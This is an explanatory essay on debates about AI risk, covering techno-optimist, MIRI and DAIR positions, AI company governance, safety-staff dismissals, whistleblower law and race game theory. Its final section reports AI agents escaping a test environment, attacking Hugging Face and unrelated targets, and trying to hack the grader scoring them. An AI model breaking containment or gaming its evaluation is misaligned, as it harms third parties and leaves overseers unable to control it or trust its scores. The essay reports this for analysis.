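Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, argued for acceleration in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He says that everything good depends on growth, and that only technology can sustain it because populations and natural resources are limited. He sees regulators mostly as obstacles because he thinks markets discover what people need. He also believes AI multiplies human intelligence and could help cure disease, so he concludes that anyone who slows it down causes deaths.

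Anyone who favours a pause should answer that last point. If a pause delays a cure by five years, it harms people, even though nobody can name them. But the calculation also has to include the chance of a disaster that ends growth altogether, and Andreessen largely dismisses the people who raise that possibility.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up, rejects the extinction argument on technical grounds. He believes the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and that intelligence alone does not produce it. He also thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, so human-level AI will need a different design, and that engineers can build in goals and safeguards as they develop it.

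MIRI replies that an AI doesn't need an urge to dominate, since control over resources is useful for almost any goal. LeCun's low opinion of language models also looks less justified now that they solve major open problems in mathematics, though that success is little evidence of how well they understand the physical world.

Timnit Gebru, like Hinton, became widely known when she left Google. She left after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harms that AI is already causing and on the power of the few organisations that control it. DAIR wants the communities affected by a technology to help choose the research questions and design the work, and to be paid for taking part. It also wants them to be free to refuse a harmful system even if engineers can build it.

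In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared Andreessen's manifesto with MIRI's *The Problem* and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy. They examined each text's picture of the future, its view of society, the role it gives science, and how much freedom it leaves people to change course.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected future without a change of course | Superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | AI entrenches existing inequality |
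| Remedy | A global "off switch" for superintelligence | Free markets and faster building | Community control and the right to refuse |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Marginalised communities |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. They recommend judging policies by observable results and adjusting them through continuous monitoring.

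Oldenburg and Papyshev's definition of determinism seems too broad. Almost every warning predicts that something bad will happen unless people act, and whoever gives one presumably believes that people can act. They also describe DAIR as the only one of the three to centre on refusing to build. Yet MIRI wants the whole world to refrain from building superintelligence, so DAIR and MIRI differ less in practice than in language.

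Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text per camp. They find similar assumptions in government policy, including an accelerationist tone in President Trump's 2025 order on AI, but acknowledge that they can't tell how such ideas reach policymakers.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* joined critics of the open letters in arguing that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

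For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

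This is how far the extinction headlines moved the average ratings. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that an effect is more than chance.

| Rating (scale) | Study 1: 3,000 in US | Study 2: 3,000 in US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 in US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
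| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The best evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, reading about extinction even made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

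The control group in the experiments read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any news about AI. Participants also saw only a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

More importantly, the dispute is about institutions' attention as well as the public's. A regulator with limited staff or a foundation with a limited budget could neglect present harms even while the public remained concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the study leaves open any effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

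Critics would still have to show that extinction warnings caused the neglect of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that the warnings increased hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then increased concern about extinction. But it grants that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

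### Messengers and polls

Hoes and Gilardi tested different messages without varying who delivered them, so their results cannot show whether people would believe Hinton more readily than the Pope. To test this, researchers would need to give everyone the same warning and randomly attribute it to a scientist, a religious leader or a company executive. The surveys on Francis's encyclical suggest that the answer would depend on the listener's politics.

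Americans were becoming more worried about AI well before the events of 2026. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Most of the famous warnings came between those two surveys, but ChatGPT was also released in that period, so the increase can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

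Pew's question was also about daily life, and people worry about other harms more than extinction. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely, even when they had just read about extinction. Campaigners for a halt to superintelligence may therefore be relying on public support that comes mostly from worries about jobs, bias and misinformation.

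### Fading attention and failed predictions

Public attention may not last long enough to affect a decision. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the effect of their headlines lasted. Opponents are campaigning too, and Hinton complained in Geneva about the huge sums spent persuading the public that regulation means slowing progress. A pope is unusually well placed to keep returning to a subject. Leo spoke about AI again on 2 December, when he urged Nobel Peace laureates to help make it "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'* (2026).

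People who fear AI may still vote based on other issues, such as prices or health care, which gives the candidates they choose little reason to act on that fear.

Precise predictions attract attention but can turn out to be wrong. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists remained in demand long after that, and critics still bring up the remark. He later said he had been thinking only of reading scans and had been wrong about the timing.

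Some of his recent forecasts are harder to check than others. Fortune reported that in December 2025 he predicted that AI would become capable of replacing "many, many jobs" in 2026. He predicted a capability rather than a number of layoffs, so people will disagree about whether he was right. His estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives is even harder to check. It is well above the 5 per cent median that Hoes and Gilardi cite from a survey of machine-learning researchers, though that survey asked about human-level AI. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid giving a date for superintelligence, so a missed deadline can't prove them wrong, but this also makes it easier for legislators to delay acting.

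In November 2026 Hinton gave a much shorter deadline. He said AI could cause a large accident within the next year, such as a temporary failure of financial systems or power grids, according to Williams (2026), *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence*. He repeated the comparison with Chernobyl in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. Because he said "could", a year without such an accident would not strictly prove him wrong, but many people will remember only the deadline. If banks and grid operators prevent an accident because they took the warning seriously, the warning may look like a false alarm.

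## Steering from inside AI companies: founders, boards and employees

People who think AI companies are careless can warn the public, as Hinton does, or try to change the industry from inside. Founders set a company's purpose, directors can dismiss founders, and employees can refuse to do the work. Each of these powers has had at least one serious test since 2018.

### The founder's argument

OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of the belief that someone will build powerful AI, so careful people should be among the builders. Sam Altman made this case to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email, which became public years later through their court fight. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In December 2015, they and nine others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, so it owed investors no return. In its 2018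 charter, OpenAI promised that if a like-minded, safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would help that project instead of competing with it.

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research until he left at the end of 2020. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic. Amodei writes that he came to believe the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so a company that did these things well could lower it.

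The argument works only if the technology is coming anyway. Otherwise, a careful company is creating the danger it wants to manage. The more such a company contributes to progress, the harder it is to say that the progress would have happened without it.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can make a whole industry safer the Race to the Top. Under this theory, Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then push other companies to adopt it. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

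Anthropic influences competitors partly by publishing new safety techniques, which they can then use. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice won them over. Those firms then have to match it or risk losing the next candidate. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes detailed risk analyses, which he expects to improve public oversight of every company's models.

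Safety techniques plausibly spread between companies, since a company usually loses little by copying one. Pressure through hiring works only if candidates can see a practice from outside and care about it enough to give up another offer, and if a rival would rather adopt it than keep losing people. A published safety policy could meet these conditions, but a six-month delay to a new model probably could not, because a rival that copied it would lose customers too.

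Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the theory. A company has more influence on its rivals if it is ahead of them, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record validates the strategy. His standard is that the world should face less risk than it would if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but people can look at which practices spread and how long they lasted.

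### Which practices spread

The clearest example is the safety framework, a document in which a company names dangerous abilities its models might gain, explains how it will test for them and sets out the safeguards each would require. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own. The order fits Amodei's account. But the British government had also asked companies for their safety policies before its 2023 summit, and the evaluation group METR was promoting the idea, so competition for staff doesn't fully explain why the frameworks spread.

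The more demanding promises in these documents have been less durable. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back more powerful models whenever its safety measures were not ready, partly because it saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors went ahead. After reviewing Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for investors, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

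The companies copied a document, which took little effort, and then loosened the parts that might have made them lose their lead. These documents are still somewhat useful because outsiders can compare what a company wrote with what it does.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for such retreats. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people in an organisation come to accept an unsafe practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before the *Challenger* space shuttle broke apart in 1986, engineers had documented erosion in the seals of its booster rockets, but each safe flight made the erosion look more acceptable. Eventually NASA was asking engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are drifting in the same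 way, because competition makes safety work look like friction and each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next.

They chose their three cases from famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. OpenAI and Anthropic also changed their policies openly and gave reasons, whereas the people at NASA barely noticed the drift. The account is most useful as a warning that sincere founders are not enough to keep standards from slipping, since NASA's standard slipped without anyone having to be reckless.

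### Whether the new companies sped up the race

OpenAI's founders wanted it to be a counterweight to Google, and it became Google's most urgent competitor. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced their own chatbot about ten weeks later.

Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot still helped push OpenAI to release ChatGPT when it did. If so, the presence of another careful company hurried OpenAI even though Anthropic had released nothing.

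Musk's case is stranger. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the month in which he also incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

Anthropic is now one of the leading AI companies, and it has to tell investors how it will stay there. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei wants a law that would prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. A company can consistently pursue something while asking for a legal limit on it, particularly if the limit would bind everyone. Until such a law exists, though, Anthropic is helping to bring the danger closer.

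AI might be nearly as advanced today without OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google had its own chips and researchers and had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two start-ups very likely brought the commercial race forward, perhaps by a year or two, though that estimate is a guess. They have also made real contributions to safety, and nobody has a good way to weigh those against the effects of an earlier race.

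### Legal devices for holding a company to its purpose

Founders can change their minds, retire or lose control to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore used company law to tie themselves to their stated missions.

OpenAI began as a non-profit. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. The non-profit's directors kept control of both organizations. They owed their legal duty to the mission, chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval.

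A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary for-profit company with a wider set of duties. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

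Public benefit corporation status mostly protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, and does little to force other directors to do so. Delaware courts will accept almost any balance that informed and disinterested directors strike, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over it, even though the intended beneficiary is humanity. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024.

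Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose members choose most of the company's directors. Like OpenAI's non-profit board, the trust is supposed to overrule investors when profit conflicts with the company's mission. OpenAI's board was the first at an AI company to try this.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned the same day.

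The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out. Over the weekend, investors pressed for his return. On Monday, Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and made clear that their colleagues could follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Harvard Law*. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

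Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there, leaving the non-profit in control of very little. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and might not have survived Altman's departure. The board had not explained itself, so undecided employees had heard only one side.

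The board tried to remove Altman because it didn't trust him, so the common description of the episode as safety against profit is only partly right. Emmett Shear, who served as interim chief executive for two days, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Former directors have since said that Altman misled them, and they repeated this in court in 2026. Since the board failed to remove him, it could hardly have made him cancel a profitable product.

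Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter draw a broader lesson in their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman is "still there", he said, but the safety-minded directors and leading researchers who shared their concerns have gone.

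The comparison is good, but Fried blames the design for a failure that may partly have been due to poor execution. The OpenAI board did not prepare the staff or investors, and it went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board that had laid out its evidence on the Friday might have kept more employees, but it would still have faced Microsoft's offer.

Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given mission guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The count omits the charitable foundations that control large Danish companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, some of them for generations. Those foundations own big stakes in the companies and lose money when the companies do, which may make them more cautious than OpenAI's directors, who held no shares.

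### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control. It dropped the proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint every director. The Foundation's safety committee can veto decisions on safety and security.

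Formally, the Foundation's directors have as much power as they did in 2023. Fried told Gioino that he doesn't expect them to do "anything crazy", since Altman picked the current board and nearly all of the Foundation's directors sit on it. He worries that their successors may be less friendly. The risk that directors will be too friendly seems at least as serious, because a veto does little to restrain a company if the people who hold it also run that company.

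Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had taken about $38 million he gave to a charity and turned it into an $800 billion business. The jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. The Daily Journal reports that jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to appeal. Musk may struggle on appeal, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

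The verdict therefore settles very little about whether a founder or donor can hold an AI non-profit to its original purpose, though it suggests that anyone who wants to try should not wait years. The attorneys general had more influence over OpenAI's structure than Musk did, because they could object before the restructuring was complete.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its trust in 2023 and gave it Class T shares, which carry the power to elect and remove directors but have no economic value. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic planned at the time for the trust's power to grow in stages until it elected a majority of the board, within four years. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

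The trust's majority did not last long. By early October one of its four seats was empty, so directors it had chosen held three of the six filled seats. The chief executive breaks any tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). A vacancy is temporary, but it can matter if the board faces a hard decision before anyone fills the seat.

Anthropic's investors had protection against its Long-Term Benefit Trust from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a failsafe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees. The required supermajority grows over time. Fried thinks this makes Anthropic's arrangement more workable than OpenAI's, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will push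 for what they want without going too far. He concedes that nobody has tested it.

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each for roughly $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Dario Amodei owns only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. An ordinary listing would have left him and his co-founders with little say, so the company issued a single Class F share, held jointly by the seven founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees received a class of shares with votes on a few limited matters.

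Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In June, Fried had described the failsafe as a power he expected outside investors to use to restrain the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, that power now belongs to the founders and employees, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to put profit first, which is good for the mission as long as the founders believe in it. If the founders stop believing in it, the trustees may not be able to restrain them either.

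| | OpenAI, 2019–2025 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The non-profit's own board | The OpenAI Foundation, for every seat | The trust for a majority, the founders' votes for most of the rest |
| What must directors serve? | The non-profit's mission | Stockholders, people affected and the public benefit, with a Foundation veto on safety | Stockholders, people affected and the public benefit |
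| Who can defeat the guardians? | Nobody in law, but staff and Microsoft did in 2023 | Nobody in law, though the two boards largely overlap | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The choice of trustees also matters. In October the four were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Experienced generalists may be better at noticing when management is deceiving itself, but they will depend on the company's staff to tell them what a model can do.

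A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but the possibility of a later job at the company makes trustees less independent. A waiting period before they could take one would be an easy fix.

### What gives employees leverage

The 2023 crisis is the best evidence of what employees can do when nearly all of them agree. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and those who do can find another job within days. They risk little by threatening to leave, and their departure could set the company back months. They also know things outsiders don't, such as which tests a company skipped.

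But OpenAI employees used this power in 2023 to bring Altman back, against directors who were trying to restrain him. Employees can use their leverage for or against safety, and those who own shares have reason to dislike anything that slows the company down. Their leverage may also shrink, because a resignation will hurt a company less if AI systems do more of the research, as the companies intend.

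Google's work on Project Maven is the usual example of employees changing a company's direction. In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense use AI to analyse drone footage. When staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

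The employees' victory on Maven was limited. The contract was tiny beside Google's revenue, so giving in cost the company little, though managers had hoped it would lead to larger contracts. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir, much as a technological determinist would have predicted. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after employees held sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By then it had more to gain from military work, and the employees who had fought over Maven had no contract or law they could use to enforce the pledge.

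### Resigning over safety

People who resign from an AI company give up influence inside it in exchange for freedom to speak. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing organisation "exit" and trying to change it "voice". He pointed out that exit can weaken voice, since the people who care most are often the first to leave.

OpenAI has lost many such people. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and spread its members around the company. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which is how the Race to the Top is supposed to work, but losing him did not persuade OpenAI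 to rebuild the team.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure that spring achieved more than Leike's. Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. Reporters could check the terms Kokotajlo objected to and OpenAI could drop them quickly, whereas Leike's complaint about the company's priorities was much harder for outsiders to verify or for OpenAI to concede.

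Some people who leave AI companies start their own, as Sutskever and Mira Murati did. Gioino notes that neither gave outside guardians power over investors. Both were at OpenAI in 2023 when its board used such power to remove Altman, whom Murati briefly replaced.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

News emerged in early October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

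OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

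The three researchers described different circumstances around their firings, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but would not put that in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not finished removing it after she asked them to. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

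In a joint letter published on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site that had reported on the subject in September. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, and feared it would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's access. They also wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

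Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a researcher can mishandle them while trying to make AI safer, so both sides may be partly right. OpenAI may also have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees. But it gave the same general explanation for three people whose own accounts have little in common, which makes the explanation hard to assess. Whatever OpenAI's motive, other staff now have reason to fear saying too much to an outside evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating exactly what employees may share with METR and who decides in doubtful cases.

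As a more general remedy, Barkett and colleagues propose that companies formally record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch. In all three disasters they studied, insiders raised concerns through the proper channels, and their superiors followed procedure in overruling them. Written records would also help in cases like this one by showing what an employee had objected to before being dismissed.

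### Whistleblower law

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. An AI company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law, so people who report it may not be protected.

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are handling the report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove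 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover contractors or most engineers outside safety work, nor does it cover reports to the press or to outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak therefore couldn't rely on it for what he told METR, although a warning he had given his own managers might qualify.

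European law protects whistleblowers more broadly in some respects. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public. The directive will do little for staff in San Francisco who have no connection with Europe. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even when nothing illegal is involved.

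Anthropic's stock market listing also gives its employees the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers people at listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. The act would protect an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous only if the engineer reported, on reasonable grounds, that the company had misled investors about the danger.

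## Company leaders' proposals to slow development together

When Anthropic weakened its safety promises in February 2026, it cited competition as one reason. By the end of the year, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits that every frontier company would accept. They were trying to escape a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company makes the best choice for itself and all end up worse off.

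### Why no company slows down alone

Two hypothetical AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Slowing down gives a company more time to make its systems safe, while racing helps it win customers and investors. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| A races | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

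If B slows down, A does better by racing (10 instead of 8). If B races, A still does better by racing (4 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although they would each have got 8 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both chief executives may sincerely want a joint slowdown, but promising to slow down won't achieve it, because each company would gain by breaking its promise.

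Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch secret racing 80 per cent of the time, early enough for the honest company to start racing too. A company that cheats then has an 80 per cent chance of getting 4 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 10, for an average of 5.2. The honest company averages 3.4.

| | B keeps the deal | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 8, 8 | 3.4, 5.2 |
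| A races | 5.2, 3.4 | 4, 4 |

A now does better by keeping the deal as long as B keeps it too. With these numbers, inspectors would only have to catch more than a third of cheats for this to hold. But if A expects B to race, A should still race, so inspection can sustain a slowdown but can't start one on its own. A also has to believe there is at least an 18 per cent chance that B will keep the deal. Public statements such as *Pacing the Frontier* may help convince A of this.

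The more a company expects to gain from racing in secret, the more likely inspectors must be to catch it in order to deter cheating. If a company valued secret racing at 50, because the first to build superintelligence might dominate everyone else for good, inspectors would have to catch more than 91 per cent of cheats.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied a more detailed version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where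 *e* is the enmity between teams. When μ is larger, the outcome depends more on capability than it otherwise would, and less on who skimps on safety.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*, or to 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

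With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Doubling the lead cuts the chance to 20 per cent, and reducing enmity to 0.2 instead eliminates it. Extra teams can raise the risk, since they make a close race more likely.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can make the race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams and with μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both know both capabilities, the chance averages 67 per cent, because a leader who knows the race is close has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

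AI companies know roughly how good their own models are. In the two-team equations, whether they should tell their rivals depends on the values of μ and *e*. When μ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, publishing both teams' capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 per cent. When μ is 10 and *e* is 1, it raises the chance from about 1 to about 10 per cent.

Although the model has only one winner and its teams choose once and can't make agreements, it is still a useful warning about what inspectors should publish. Confirming that a rival is keeping its promise makes slowing down less risky, but revealing that the rival is close behind may make the leader speed up.

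### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei says the swarm attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

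In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), added that the agents had respected one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but had taken other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere. He sees this as a weakness of rewarding good behaviour during training, which works well on average but may fail in situations the training did not cover.

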